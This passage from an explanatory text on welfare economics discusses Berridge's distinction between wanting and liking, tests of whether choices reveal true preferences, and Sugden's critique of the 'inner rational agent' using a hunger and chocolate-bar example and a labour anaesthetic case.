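Enjoyment is a narrower measure than well-being, but it can help with food and drugs. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting a reward from liking it, and the two did not change together in the rats given amphetamine. Suppose a researcher gives the canteen's customers soup or salad at random, regardless of what they ordered, and asks how much they enjoyed it. If hunger makes people order more soup and also enjoy it more, their orders changed at least partly because soup became worth more to them. If they order more soup but enjoy it no more than when they are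 full, hunger may have increased their wanting more than their liking.

Even then, they may have wanted soup for a reason other than pleasure, such as staying full until dinner. We also can't use enjoyment to judge the childbirth case, because the woman who planned to go without an anaesthetic never expected to enjoy the pain.

### Is there a true preference to find?

All of these tests assume that the person has a preference that at least one of her choices fails to express. Sugden (2015), in *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, thinks that such a preference is often an illusion. In his view, many economists picture a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. They try to work out what the inner agent would choose without the shell, but never explain how that agent would reach a decision.

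Sugden considers a hungry person who orders a chocolate bar for next week. Choosing between the bar and an apple requires the person to weigh energy, taste, refreshment and health. Hunger draws their attention to energy, so they are more likely to choose the bar. Sugden argues that attention normally works this way, and that it is useful for it to go to whatever is currently important. An economist who calls the choice an error must say how much attention each feature should have received.

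The economist can't define the right amount of attention as equal attention to every feature, because there is no single way to count the features. If the apple is better for the person's weight, that could count as one advantage or two, since he may care about both his health and his looks. Nor can the economist define it as the amount that would reveal the person's true preference, because the true preference was supposed to be the one he would show if he paid the right amount of attention.

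This is a serious objection to the models of inattention described earlier, in which true utility gives every feature its full weight. It has less force when the person is mistaken about a fact. If he orders the bar because he wrongly expects to be as hungry next week as he is now, he can discover his mistake without anyone deciding how much he should care about energy. But if he predicted his hunger correctly and found energy more important while he was ordering, Sugden's question about the right amount of attention has no obvious answer.

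Sugden prefers to judge policies by the opportunities they give people, not by how well they satisfy preferences. A hospital that took this approach could offer the anaesthetic throughout labour without deciding whether the woman's plan or her request was the mistake. But if she had asked the staff in advance to refuse her, they would still have to choose between giving her the opportunity to bind herself and the opportunity to change her mind.
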